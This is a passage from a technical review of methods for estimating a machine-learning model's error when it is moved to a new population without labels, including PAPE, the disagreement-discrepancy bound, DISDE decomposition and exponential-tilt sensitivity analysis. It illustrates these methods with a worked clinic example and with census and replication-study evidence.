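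PAPE assumes covariate shift and overlap, and it needs good weights. Białek and colleagues prove that its error in estimating accuracy is at most the calibration error that remains in the target, which an analyst can't measure without labels. They also say that PAPE works best with few inputs, so it doesn't solve the problem of weighting images. PAPE is less noisy than ordinary reweighting in small batches because it averages probabilities instead of errors that are either 0 or 1. The proof of this advantage assumes no shift and perfect calibration.

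They tested PAPE on US census data with five prediction tasks, 50 states and five types of model, which gave 959 usable combinations. They trained the models on data from 2015, fitted the estimators on data from 2016, and estimated performance on batches of 2,000 people from 2017 and 2018. The table gives the average error in units of the standard error of a batch. The last column covers eight datasets from the TableShift benchmark, where the assumption of covariate shift may not hold.

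| Method | Census, accuracy | Census, F1 | TableShift, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 1.62 | 2.53 | 2.11 |
| ATC | 1.58 | 2.97 | 1.94 |
| DoC | 1.13 | 2.56 | 1.74 |
| Calibrated confidence | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.79 |
| Importance weighting | 1.04 | 1.07 | 1.59 |
| PAPE | 0.97 | 0.90 | 1.52 |

Even if accuracy had never changed, random variation between batches would have given the "no change" row a score of about 0.8, so PAPE's 0.97 is close to the best one could expect. Its lead over ordinary importance weighting is small, though. ATC did well on images, but here it was barely better than assuming no change, and it was worse for F1, which it wasn't designed to estimate. On TableShift, even PAPE was off by one and a half standard errors.

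### Agreement between separately trained models

Another approach is to train two models on the same data with different random settings, and use the share of target cases on which they disagree as the estimated error rate. To see when this works, take a yes-or-no outcome and one kind of input. Let p be the share of models trained in this way that answer "yes", and r the share of cases for which "yes" is correct. Then, for models picked at random,

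chance that two models disagree = 2p(1 − p)

chance that one model is wrong = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r

The disagreement rate and the error rate are equal if r = p, so the method works if the models as a group are calibrated in the target population. If 80% of the models answer "yes" and "yes" is correct for 80% of cases, both rates are 32%. If "yes" becomes correct for only 50% of cases, the error rate rises to 50%, but the disagreement rate stays at 32%.

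The method also fails when models make the same mistakes. If two models label every patient healthy, they never disagree, so the estimated error rate is 0%. Garg and colleagues found that the estimate from disagreement was off by 24 points on handwritten digits, more than any other method they tried on those data. Li, Zhao and colleagues warn that agreement may even increase when models are consistently wrong.

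Agreement-on-the-line, which Christina Baek and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses the agreement among many models to predict their accuracy in the target. On some benchmarks, a plot of the models' target accuracy against their source accuracy forms nearly a straight line, after a suitable rescaling. Baek and colleagues found that when this happens, plotting how often pairs of models agree in the target against how often they agree in the source gives nearly the same line. The analyst can fit the agreement line without target labels and use it to predict a model's target accuracy from its source accuracy. Suppose, ignoring the rescaling, that pairs that agree on 90% of source cases agree on 70% of target cases, and that pairs that agree on 80% of source cases agree on 55% of target cases. Target agreement then falls by 1.5 points for each point that source agreement falls, so a model with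 a source accuracy of 86% has a predicted target accuracy of 64%.

Without target labels, an analyst can check whether the agreement points form a line, but not whether the accuracy points fall on the same line. If the outcomes change but the inputs don't, the accuracy line can move while the agreement line stays where it was.

### The disagreement-discrepancy bound

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, give an upper limit on the error rate instead of a best guess. For a model h and any other model h′, they define the disagreement discrepancy as

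Δ(h, h′) = share of target cases on which they disagree − share of source cases on which they disagree

A model that always gave the true label would disagree with h exactly when h is wrong. It follows that

target error = source error + Δ(h, truth)

The analyst can't calculate the last term, but can train a "critic" that agrees with h as often as possible in the source and disagrees as often as possible in the target. If the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the truth, then

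target error ≤ source error + Δ(h, critic)

The full bound adds an allowance for sampling error of √[(n + 4m) ln(1/δ) / (2nm)], where n is the number of source cases, m is the number of target cases and δ is the permitted probability that the bound fails. For δ = 1%, the allowance is 3.4 percentage points with 10,000 cases from each population and 10.7 points with 1,000 from each.

In the running example, the best critic matches the model on younger patients and classifies every older patient as ill. It disagrees with the model on 20% of source patients and 60% of target patients, so the bound is 8% + 40% = 48% before the allowance. This is above both possible error rates, 14% and 20%, and would fail only if more than 77% of older target patients were ill. The bound can therefore hold under a conditional shift, but here it is too loose to be very useful.

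The critic must be simple, so Rosenfeld and Garg use linear functions of the network's internal features or of its output scores. They argue that if no simple rule both fits the source and implies a high error rate for the model on the target, it is more likely that the error rate is low than that the true rule is very complicated. Ben-David said the covariate shift assumption needs this kind of restriction for complex inputs. But as Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge, their assumption is equivalent to the bound itself, apart from sampling error. The main reason to believe it is therefore that the bound has held on benchmarks.

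In tests on 11 image datasets, the true error rate of models trained by ordinary methods stayed within the bound in 99% of cases when the critic used output scores and in 100% when it used internal features. ATC's estimate was at least as high as the true error rate in only 30% of cases, and the estimate from average confidence in 12%, so both usually underestimated the error. An estimator equally likely to err in either direction would reach about 50%. But the bound was less precise than ATC. It differed from the true error rate by an average of 15 percentage points with output scores and 28 with internal features, compared with 6.7 for ATC.

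Rosenfeld and Garg also predicted where the bound was likely to fail. Some training methods are designed to make source and target data look alike in the network's internal features. A critic that relies on those features then can't disagree much more in the target than in the source, whatever the true labels are. For models trained this way, the bound based on output scores held in only 75% of cases.

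In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) show that with more than two labels, training can miss the best critic even with unlimited data, which makes the bound too low. The training objective compares the score of the model's chosen label with the average score of all the others, but the critic disagrees if even one other label scores higher. They propose an objective that lowers the probability the critic gives to the model's chosen label. It found a larger discrepancy than the original objective did in almost 80% of 130 combinations of model and shift. But when they set the permitted failure rate low, the bound failed more often than permitted with either objective.

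### Estimates that don't move when outcomes do

Like drift alarms, these methods don't use outcomes from the target population. The table applies them to the running example. In the last column, the age mix matches the source, and only the older group's illness rate has changed. The bound leaves out the allowance for sampling error.

| | Ages change, group rates don't | Ages change, older group's rate rises to 30% | Only the older group's rate rises to 30% |
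|---|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 14% | 20% | 10% |
| Average confidence (92% for everyone) | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Average confidence (95% younger, 80% older) | 14% | 14% | 8% |
| PAPE | 14% | 14% | 8% |
| Disagreement between two models that clear everyone | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Disagreement-discrepancy bound | 48% | 48% | 8% |

The first two columns have the same estimates because the ages are the same. In the last column even the bound is too low, since no critic can disagree more in the target than in the source when the inputs have the same distribution. ATC has the same weakness. In the earlier example, four of the ten target scores are below 0.70 whether the model is wrong about none of the ten cases or all of them. An outside model such as CLIP doesn't help, because it uses only the image. Białek and colleagues state that PAPE will not work under conditional shift.

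Papers on these methods don't all define "covariate shift" the same way. Białek and colleagues and Marchant and colleagues use the ordinary definition. Li, Zhao and colleagues require only that "the label space remains unchanged", meaning that the possible labels are the same in both populations. All three columns of the table meet that condition, since every patient is either ill or healthy. So does the 2017 change in the definition of high blood pressure, which kept the labels "yes" and "no" but changed who should get which. The weaker condition therefore allows any conditional shift among the same labels, so an analyst can't use it to justify an error estimate. Good results under this looser definition show only that a method works on the benchmarks its developers chose.

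## What past transfers show about the size of each shift

Measuring a conditional shift requires target labels, which often arrive later. A clinic that adopted a model two years ago may now know which of its cleared patients were ill. With outcomes from both populations, an analyst can separate the change in error caused by a different mix of inputs from the change caused by different outcomes for the same inputs. This comes too late for that transfer, but it shows how far off a reweighted estimate would have been. Such results from many transfers are the best evidence on how often the covariate shift assumption holds.

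### Splitting a change in error into three terms

Cai and colleagues' method, distribution shift decomposition (DISDE), needs labelled cases from both populations, but the target sample can be far too small to train a new model. Few inputs have enough labelled cases in both populations to compare R_P(x) with R_Q(x) directly, so DISDE compares average error rates over the shared distribution S, in which an input's frequency is proportional to p(x)q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)).

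The change in error from source to target is the sum of three terms:

- **Source to shared:** E_S[R_P(X)] − E_P[R_P(X)]
- **Conditional:** E_S[R_Q(X) − R_P(X)]
- **Shared to target:** E_Q[R_Q(X)] − E_S[R_Q(X)]

The sum is exact for any choice of S, because the two averages over S cancel out.

A large source-to-shared term means the target has more of the cases the model often got wrong in the source, so retraining on reweighted source data may be enough. A large conditional term means outcomes differ between the two populations for inputs they share, so the analyst needs new variables or new labels. A large shared-to-target term means the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in the source, and the remedy is to collect data on those inputs. Cai and colleagues warn that the boundary between the source-to-shared and shared-to-target terms is somewhat arbitrary.

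The algorithm has five steps:

1. Calculate the model's error rate in each labelled sample.
2. Pool the inputs and train a classifier to tell target cases from source cases. Let π(x) be its probability that a case with input x comes from the target, and α the target's share of the pool.
3. Give each source case the weight π / [(1 − α)π + α(1 − π)] and each target case the weight (1 − π) / [(1 − α)π + α(1 − π)].
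4. Calculate the weighted error rate in each sample, dividing by the sum of the weights. This gives both populations' error rates on the shared mix of inputs.
5. Put the four error rates in order (source, source on the shared mix, target on the shared mix, target) and subtract each from the next.

In the running example, suppose the analyst has outcomes for 1,000 source patients and 500 target patients, so that α is one third.

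| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Source patients | 800 | 200 |
| Target patients | 200 | 300 |
| Probability of coming from the target | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Weight of a source patient | 0.5 | 1.125 |
| Weight of a target patient | 2 | 0.75 |

With these weights, the younger group makes up 64% of each sample and the older group 36%. The weighted error rate is 0.64 × 5% + 0.36 × 20% = 10.4% in the source and 0.64 × 5% + 0.36 × 30% = 14% in the target. The four error rates are therefore 8%, 10.4%, 14% and 20%, and the differences between consecutive rates are 2.4, 3.6 and 6 percentage points, the same as before.

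Unlike importance weights, these weights have an upper limit, which here is 1.5 for a source patient, however common such patients are in the target. The terms can still be imprecise. With samples of this size, the conditional term of 3.6 points has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so its 95% interval runs from almost 0 to about 7. For real data, Cai and colleagues recommend the bootstrap, which repeats the whole calculation on many random resamples of the cases. They prove that a variant using random halves of the data gives valid intervals under certain conditions, including overlap, and find that the ordinary bootstrap gives similar results.

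DISDE compares only two populations at a time, and it works only with performance measures that are averages over cases, which excludes the F1 score. The analyst can replace X with another description of a case, such as a subset of the inputs or a neural network's internal features. Replacing X with the outcome Y measures label shift.

### The conditional term depends on the reference mix

Cai and colleagues mention two other choices for S, the smaller of p(x) and q(x), and the sum of the two wherever neither is much smaller than the other. An analyst could also use the source's inputs or the target's. In the running example, only the older group's error rate changes, rising by 10 points, so the conditional term is 10 points times the share of older patients in the reference mix.

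| Reference mix | Older patients | Source to reference | Conditional | Reference to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source's inputs | 20% | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Smaller of p and q | 33% | 2 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| pq/(p + q) | 36% | 2.4 | 3.6 | 6 |
| Sum of p and q | 40% | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Target's inputs | 60% | 6 | 6 | 0 |

All five rows describe the same 12-point rise, but the share attributed to conditional shift ranges from a sixth to a half. Cai and colleagues report that their conclusions were not very sensitive to the choice of shared distribution. The three shared distributions in the table do give similar estimates of conditional shift, from 3.3 to 4 points, but using the source's or the target's own inputs gives quite different estimates.

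The last row is the relevant one for judging a reweighted estimate, because its conditional term equals the 6 points by which the estimate falls short. The standard split understates this shortfall here, but it can also overstate it. If the younger group's rate had risen by 10 points instead, the conditional term would be 6.4 points on the shared mix but only 4 on the target's inputs. An analyst with labels from a past transfer should therefore also reweight the old source errors to the target and compare the result with the target's true error rate. However, this comparison will be less reliable than DISDE's when overlap is poor.

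### Tests on census records and satellite images

Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on cases where they knew or suspected what had changed. The table gives each term in percentage points of lost accuracy.

| Task and transfer | Source to shared | Conditional | Shared to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment: West Virginia to Maryland | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| Employment: only people up to 25, to all ages | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
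| Employment: too many people up to 25, to all ages | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |
| Land use: ordinary training | 2.8 | 0.0 | 4.6 |
| Land use: matched features | 0.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |

The employment model was right about 70% of people in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. DISDE attributed about three quarters of the drop to conditional shift, with a standard error of about 1 point for that term. Cai and colleagues had created the shift by leaving education out of the inputs. Education affects employment, and people in Maryland tend to have more of it. When the researchers added education and retrained the model on West Virginia data, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. The test shows that DISDE can detect a conditional shift caused by a missing variable, but it provides little evidence of how common such shifts are because the researchers chose which variable to hide.

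In the two age experiments, the source over-represented people up to 25, most of whom are still in school and whose employment is easy to predict. When the source had no one older, almost all of the loss was in the shared-to-target term, and training on people of all ages raised accuracy in the general population from 66% to 73%. When the source had some older people, but too few, the loss was smaller and the source-to-shared term was larger. Reweighting the existing training data then raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

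The conditional term in the first age experiment was zero, but the shared mix contained nobody over 25, so the term measures only whether outcomes differed among people aged 25 or under. If older people's outcomes had followed a different rule in the target, DISDE would have counted the resulting errors in the shared-to-target term, as input shift. Chen and Xia's measure, by contrast, can count an ordinary effect of age as conditional shift. When the populations don't overlap, the split between input shift and conditional shift depends on each method's conventions.

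The satellite experiment used models that classify land use. The source images dated from before 2013, while the target images dated from 2016 or later and had a different mix of world regions. Cai and colleagues compared ordinary training with a domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), which learns features that look alike in the source and the target. They applied DISDE to each network's features instead of the raw pixels. DANN reduced the two input terms from a combined 7.4 points to 1.7, but the conditional term rose from about 0 to 5.3. The total loss of accuracy barely changed, and DANN did no better on the target than ordinary training.

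DANN made the inputs from the two periods look the same by changing what the features recorded, so images with the same features had different chances of a given label in each period. An analyst who reweighted errors on DANN's features would probably have missed most of the loss. Reweighting on the ordinary features would have accounted for nearly all of it, if the target's less common inputs followed the same pattern as the shared ones.

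### How common conditional shift is in tabular data

The largest collections of DISDE results come from tabular data, where each case is a row of recorded facts. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses five datasets drawn from the US census, traffic accidents and taxi trips. The table shows the paper's seven illustrative transfers. Its last column gives the R² of a straight line that predicts target accuracy from source accuracy across 22 algorithms with 200 settings each. An R² of 1 means a perfect fit.

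| Task and transfer | Loss of accuracy (points) | Share due to conditional shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips: New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Income: California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving house: Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Public health insurance: Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Traffic accidents: California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
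| Public health insurance: 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income: mostly young to mostly old, California | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues created the last transfer by resampling Californians by age, because the natural shifts they found were mostly conditional. Across 169 pairs of populations in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points, conditional shift accounted for over half of the loss in 87% of pairs and over 60% in 70% of pairs. The paper's introduction gives a slightly lower figure of 80% for pairs that were primarily conditional. An August 2025 revision, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* by Wang, Liu and colleagues, covers eight datasets and 172 pairs and still finds that conditional shifts are the most common.

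Agreement-on-the-line works only if source and target accuracy lie close to a line. The R² column shows that this line fits poorly in the five transfers with mainly conditional shift and much better in the two with mainly covariate shift.

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied DISDE to many more transfers in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*. For each of three census tasks (predicting income, house moves and public health insurance), they moved models from each of 51 state-level areas to the other 50, for a total of 7,650 transfers. They found that the shifts were mainly conditional, but their plots show only the 500 transfers in each task with the largest conditional terms, so they don't show what a typical transfer looks like.

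Another result in the same paper suggests that only a minority of transfers involve severe conditional shifts. Zeng and colleagues adapted each model to its new state with 32 labelled cases. On the insurance task, this raised the F1 score by an average of 5.4 points in the 500 transfers with the largest conditional shifts, but by only 1.2 points across all 2,550. If conditional shifts were as large in most transfers as in those 500, the labels would probably have helped more evenly.

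#### How far the results generalise

Liu and colleagues counted only pairs with a large loss of accuracy. Their 87% therefore describes the usual cause of a large loss, not how often moving a model leads to one. An analyst without target labels doesn't know whether the coming transfer will produce a large loss.

The studies also share much of their data and their method. The American Community Survey, a yearly census survey, supplied the employment data, three of Liu and colleagues' five original datasets, and the data for all three of Zeng and colleagues' tasks. All these studies used DISDE, and Hongseok Namkoong co-authored each. The 7,650 transfers reuse the same 51 areas, so a peculiarity of one state's labour market would affect 100 transfers in each task. The results support the claim that conditional shift is common between US states in a few social and economic outcomes, but they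 don't amount to thousands of independent tests.

Liu and colleagues found little sign of conditional shift in five popular benchmarks that compare demographic groups. In the Adult census dataset, for example, they trained a model on white men and tested it on non-white women. They measured relative regret, the percentage by which the model's error rate exceeded that of the best model of the same type for the target group. If the model's error rate is 24% and the best model's is 20%, the relative regret is 20%. The regret was small in all five benchmarks, which they took as a sign that the relation between inputs and outcomes largely carried over.

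But small regret doesn't show that a reweighted error estimate would be right. Regret measures whether the best decisions have changed, and the error rate can change even when they haven't. In the running example, when illness among older patients rises from 20% to 30%, the best rule based on age still clears everyone. The old model's relative regret is therefore zero, although the reweighted estimate is 6 points too low.

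#### TableShift's partly different picture

Results from *TableShift*, a benchmark of 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks, seem to show the opposite. In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) found no clear relation between the loss of accuracy and their measure of conditional shift. But the loss rose with the change in the frequency of the outcome (correlation 0.71). Source accuracy and this change together accounted for more than 99% of the variation in target accuracy. Gardner and colleagues suggested that covariate shift might explain most of the remaining variation, but they called the finding exploratory.

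A change in the outcome's frequency isn't enough to tell which shift caused it. In the running example, the illness rate rises from 8% to 14% when only the ages change, and to 20% when the older group's rate rises too. The error rate equals the illness rate in every case, because the model predicts that no one is ill. Across many such clinics, the error rate would correlate perfectly with the illness rate, whatever mix of covariate and conditional shift caused the changes.

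TableShift's measure of conditional shift also isn't in units of error. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025), which adopts the benchmark's measures, describes it as a Fréchet distance between two distributions. The distance can be large when the changes hardly affect the model's errors, and small when they fall on the cases where the model is most vulnerable. The lack of a relation in TableShift between this measure and the loss of performance is therefore weak evidence that conditional shift does little harm. The 2025 evaluation also uses DISDE, which splits the loss of performance itself.

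The benchmark provides useful evidence about selection. Its models lost only 1.3 points of accuracy on income, 2.4 on food stamps and 2.6 on voting when moved to a new region. They were trained on data from several regions, unlike the models in the state-to-state transfers, and this may have helped. The larger losses came from other kinds of split. For example, a model that predicts students' answers lost 34.5 points when moved to new schools, and a model of public health insurance lost 14.5 when moved to people with a different disability status. If the inputs include the characteristic that separates the groups, the source and target don't overlap, and neither reweighting nor DISDE can compare them fully.

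These results are good reason to doubt that the covariate shift assumption holds for records about people in a new place, particularly when the records omit local economic conditions or policies. They don't support a fixed figure for how much of the error a reweighted estimate will miss.

#### Finding where outcomes have changed

A conditional term is a single number, but the change it measures may affect only certain cases. To find those cases, Liu and colleagues train one model on source outcomes and another on target outcomes, weighting both samples towards the shared mix. They then fit a small decision tree to the difference between the two models' predictions. For income in California and Puerto Rico, the tree identified people with a college education who worked in management, business or education. An analyst could use this result to decide which records need another variable, or where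 to collect more labels. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) proposes a way to identify which features contribute to a conditional shift, without prior knowledge of the dataset.

### Why image labels may be more stable

Liu and colleagues expect conditional shift to be less common in images and text, except in data with severe labelling errors. A photograph of a dog usually contains everything an annotator needs to label it, whereas a census record leaves out much of what determines a person's income. Zeng and colleagues likewise say that covariate shifts are common in computer vision because good human labels are consistent across images. Both groups argue for this instead of measuring it.

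In the satellite experiment with ordinary training, the conditional term was −0.04 points (standard error 0.4), while the two input terms added up to more than 7 points. This fits the argument, but it is only one dataset, and the result changed completely when DANN produced the features.

The argument is weaker when the label records something outside the image, such as whether a patient died within a year, because unrecorded facts about the patient can matter as much as they do with tabular data. An analyst should therefore ask how much of the information that determines the outcome is in the input, not just whether the input is an image.

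### Evidence from 680 replication studies

Researchers who generalise experimental results face the same problem when they know a treatment's effect at one site and want to predict it at another, where they know only what the participants are like. In *Beyond Reweighting* (2024), Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler examined 680 studies from two large replication projects, in which researchers at 65 sites tested 25 hypotheses. Because every study has results, they could predict the effect at one site from another site's data and check the prediction.

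Intervals that assumed covariate shift contained the target's result less often than they should have. The conditional shift that remained after adjusting for participants' recorded characteristics was therefore too large to ignore. Jin and colleagues also cite an analysis of welfare-to-work programmes by Lu and colleagues, in which such characteristics explained less than 10% of the differences between sites.

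More surprisingly, Jin and colleagues found that the conditional shift was usually no larger than the covariate shift after they standardised both shifts. They divided each shift by the amount that the relevant quantity varied between people in the source, and the pattern appeared only after this step. An analyst can measure covariate shift without target outcomes, and so might learn something about the likely size of the conditional shift, which can't be measured without them.

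In the running example, the covariate shift and the conditional shift each add 6 points to the error rate, but the conditional shift is less than a quarter as large when both are measured in standard deviations. The share of older patients rises from 20% to 60%, a change of 0.4. In the source, a variable that equals 1 for older patients and 0 for younger ones has a standard deviation of √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4, so the covariate shift is 0.4/0.4 = 1 standard deviation. The conditional shift adds 6 points to the error rate that age predicts. Among source patients, the part of the error that age doesn't predict has a standard deviation of about 26 points, so the conditional shift is 6/26, or about 0.23 standard deviations.

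#### The random-shift model

Jin and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which populations differ through many small, random changes. Imagine dividing the source into K equally common kinds of people, who differ in unrecorded ways as well as recorded ones. Moving to a new site multiplies the frequency of each kind by an independent random factor with mean 1 and variance v. Let f be any quantity with a value for each kind of person, such as age or the chance of an error. When K is large, the change in its average is approximately

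E_Q[f] − E_P[f] ≈ (1/K) Σ (Wₖ − 1)(fₖ − E_P[f]), summed over the kinds k

where Wₖ is the random factor for kind k. This change has mean 0 and variance δ² Var_P(f), where δ² = v/K. Dividing it by the standard deviation of f leaves a random number whose typical size is δ, whatever f is. Recorded and unrecorded characteristics therefore shift by similar amounts on the standardised scale, and the analyst can estimate δ from the recorded ones.

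The model also explains why reweighting can correct so little even when the conditional shift isn't unusually large. Split a patient's error into R_P(X), the part that the inputs predict, and the remainder. Under the model, the typical effects of the covariate and conditional shifts are

δ × SD_P(R_P(X)) and δ × SD_P(ℓ − R_P(X))

where SD_P is the standard deviation in the source and ℓ is the loss. In the running example, these standard deviations are 6 and 26 points, because age explains only about 5% of the variance in individual errors. A typical random shift would therefore change the error rate over four times as much through the conditional part as through age. The same reasoning fits the welfare-to-work finding: if recorded characteristics predict little of what happens to individuals, differences in those characteristics will usually explain little of the difference between sites.

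An analyst who knows the likely size of the conditional shift still doesn't know its direction. In the model, the change in the unpredicted part of the error is uncorrelated with the change in the inputs. A large shift in age, for example, is a reason to expect a larger conditional shift, but not to expect the error rate to be above the reweighted estimate rather than below it.

The link between the size of the covariate shift and the size of the conditional shift depends on the same random process affecting both. *Learning Under Random Distributional Shifts* (Bansak, Paulson and Rothenhäusler) uses a related model with many random shocks to the relationship between inputs and outcomes, but it allows the inputs to change in any way, so the size of the input change alone doesn't indicate the size of the shocks. For example, when someone deliberately selects the target population by opening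 a clinic for older patients, the age mix changes greatly, but illness rates within each age group may hardly change.

#### From replicated effects to model errors

Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes from replication projects in which every site followed a common protocol. Giving all participants the same materials and measuring their responses in the same way removes some of the most common causes of conditional shift, such as different equipment or different definitions of a disease. Hospitals that adopt a model developed elsewhere rarely have that much in common with the original site, so their conditional shifts may be larger relative to their covariate shifts.

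The studies also measured effects, not the errors of a prediction model. An effect is usually a difference between two groups at the same site, so anything that raises both groups' responses equally cancels out. Suppose participants at one site score 10 points higher than similar people elsewhere, with or without the treatment. The treatment effect is the same as at other sites, but a model trained at those sites to predict individual scores from participants' characteristics will give predictions that are 10 points too low for everyone at this one. Patterns in effects may therefore underestimate the conditional shift in a model's errors.

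The random-shift model is least plausible when a single decision changes many outcomes in the same direction. For example, the 2017 change in the American definition of high blood pressure changed many patients' diagnoses but not their recorded characteristics. A prediction based on the pattern in the replication studies would therefore have been little or no conditional shift.

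## Reporting a range when the assumption may fail

An analyst who doubts that covariate shift holds can report the range of error rates that a limited conditional shift would allow. The simplest such range follows from the bias formula. If the average change in conditional risk over the target's inputs is at most 6 percentage points in either direction, the 14% estimate in the running example becomes a range from 8% to 20%. The 6 is a sensitivity parameter, which the analyst chooses instead of estimating.

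Limiting the change in percentage points is awkward when error rates differ between groups. A rise of 6 points would more than double the younger group's 5% error rate, and a fall of 6 points is impossible. Most methods therefore limit the change in the odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen.

### The exponential tilt

In their 2023 paper on sensitivity analysis, Steingrimsson and colleagues assume that the target's outcome distribution is a "tilted" version of the source's:

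Q(y|x) = e^(η t(y)) P(y|x) / E_P[e^(η t(Y)) | X = x]

Here t is a fixed increasing function, η is the sensitivity parameter, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the outcome is 1 or 0 and t(y) = y, the odds of a 1 are e^η times as high in the target as in the source, for every input. Setting η = 0 gives covariate shift, and η = 0.69 doubles the odds.

The target's conditional risk is the average loss under the tilted distribution. Averaging it over the target's inputs gives the target risk for a fixed η:

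risk(η) = E_Q[ E_P[ℓ(f(X), Y) e^(η t(Y)) | X] / E_P[e^(η t(Y)) | X] ]

The inner averages need only source data and the outer one only target inputs, so the data determine the answer once the analyst has picked η. For a yes-or-no outcome with source probability r(x), the fraction inside becomes

[ℓ₁ e^η r(x) + ℓ₀ (1 − r(x))] / [e^η r(x) + 1 − r(x)]

where ℓ₁ and ℓ₀ are the losses when the outcome is 1 and 0. In the running example the model clears everyone, so ℓ₁ = 1 and ℓ₀ = 0, and the odds of illness are also the odds of error.

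| Odds multiplier | Younger | Older | Target error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 11.1% | 7.7% |
| 0.8 | 4.0% | 16.7% | 11.6% |
| 1 (covariate shift) | 5% | 20% | 14% |
| 1.2 | 5.9% | 23.1% | 16.2% |
| 1.37 | 6.7% | 25.5% | 18.0% |
| 2 | 9.5% | 33.3% | 23.8% |

If the odds of error in each group may double or halve, the 14% estimate becomes a range from 7.7% to 23.8%. Suppose the clinic will use the model only if its error rate is at most 18%. The reweighted estimate meets that limit, but the error rate exceeds it once the odds are multiplied by more than about 1.37. This break-even value is often more useful than the range, because the clinic can ask whether the odds of illness for patients of the same age could be 37% higher than at the source clinic, instead of having to estimate the size of the conditional shift. If only the older group's odds can change, the break-even multiplier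 is 1.45.

The range from 7.7% to 23.8% does not include sampling error. With 1,000 source patients and a known age mix in the target, the standard error is about 1.1 points at the lower end and 2.4 at the upper end. Adding the usual 95% margins widens the range to between 5.6% and 28.6%. More source patients would shrink the margins but not the original range. Sampling error also lowers the break-even multiplier, to about 1.05 for a clinic that wants the upper 95% limit to stay below 18%.

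The tilt removes some of the protection that a doubly robust estimator normally gives. Steingrimsson and colleagues extend that estimator to any fixed η, but for a yes-or-no outcome, their main version is guaranteed to approach the right answer only if the model of the source's outcome probabilities is correct. A correct model of the weights no longer makes up for a wrong outcome model, because the tilt uses the outcome probabilities. The estimator still allows flexible machine-learning methods for both models.

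### Choosing η from a plausible outcome rate

Few people have an opinion about η, but a doctor may know roughly how common a disease is in the new population. Steingrimsson and colleagues use such knowledge to choose the range. For a yes-or-no outcome, they look for the η at which the tilted probabilities, averaged over the target's inputs, equal a stated outcome rate μ:

E_Q[ e^η r(X) / (e^η r(X) + 1 − r(X)) ] = μ

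The lowest and highest plausible values of μ then give the lowest and highest values of η. This would be circular in the running example, because the illness rate among cleared patients is the error rate. The method helps when the model makes both positive and negative predictions, or when the loss depends on predicted probabilities.

Their application uses the Coronary Artery Surgery Study, in which some patients with heart disease agreed to have their treatment chosen at random and others declined. The source population was the 430 patients who declined randomization and had surgery. The target population was the randomized patients who had surgery, and the analysis used only their covariates. The researchers fitted a model of death within ten years on about half of the source patients and evaluated it on the rest.

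Among the source patients, 18.6% died within ten years. The researchers allowed the target's rate to be between half and twice that, or 9.3% to 37.2%, which corresponds to η between −0.95 and 1.25. A target patient's odds of death could then be 0.39 to 3.5 times those of a similar source patient. Over this range, the estimated Brier score went from 0.11 to 0.27.

Much of this wide range has little to do with this particular model. The Brier score rises as deaths become more common, whether or not the predictions distinguish one patient from another. For example, a model that gave every patient an 18.6% risk would score 0.09 if 9.3% died and 0.27 if 37.2% died. Half and double are also round numbers rather than estimates from another study of such patients. An analyst with data from a registry or an earlier trial could probably justify a much narrower range.

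### Letting the shift vary from case to case

A single η moves the odds of the outcome in the same direction for everyone. This is harmless in the running example, because more illness always means more errors there. But a single η can be badly misleading for a model that predicts the outcome for some people and its absence for others.

Suppose a population has two groups of equal size. A model labels everyone in the first group healthy and everyone in the second group ill, and it is wrong about 20% of each group. If the odds of illness double in both groups, the error rate rises to 33.3% in the first group and falls to 11.1% in the second, so the overall rate is 22.2%. Halving the odds in both groups also gives 22.2%. The overall error rate therefore ranges from 20% to 22.2% if the odds change by the same factor in both groups, up to doubling or halving. If each group's odds may double or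 halve separately, the range is 11.1% to 33.3%.

Knowing the outcome rate doesn't solve this. Suppose illness rises from 20% to 30% in the first group and falls from 80% to 70% in the second. Half the population is still ill, so matching the outcome rate gives η = 0 and an estimated error rate of 20%, but the true error rate is 30%. An analyst should use a common tilt only when there is reason to expect a common cause, such as a disease that has become more frequent everywhere. Otherwise it is safer to limit the change in odds at each input and let its direction vary.

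#### Comparing two models

Choi, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Comparing survival prediction models with sharp bounds on Brier-risk differences*, apply such a limit to a hospital's choice between an existing model and a candidate. Both models predict the probability that a patient will survive beyond a fixed date, and the outcomes are not yet known. For each pair of predictions, the log-odds of survival may differ between source and target by up to γ in either direction. With γ = 0.2, the target's odds are between 0.82 and 1.22 times the source's.

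Let q₀ be the existing model's prediction, q₁ the candidate's, and m the target's true survival probability for patients with those two predictions. The candidate's Brier score minus the existing model's is

E_Q[q₁² − q₀² − 2(q₁ − q₀) m]

A negative value favours the candidate. The value is linear in m, so its extremes are easy to find. Where the candidate predicts better survival than the existing model, its worst case is the lowest survival that γ allows, and where it predicts worse survival, its worst case is the highest that γ allows.

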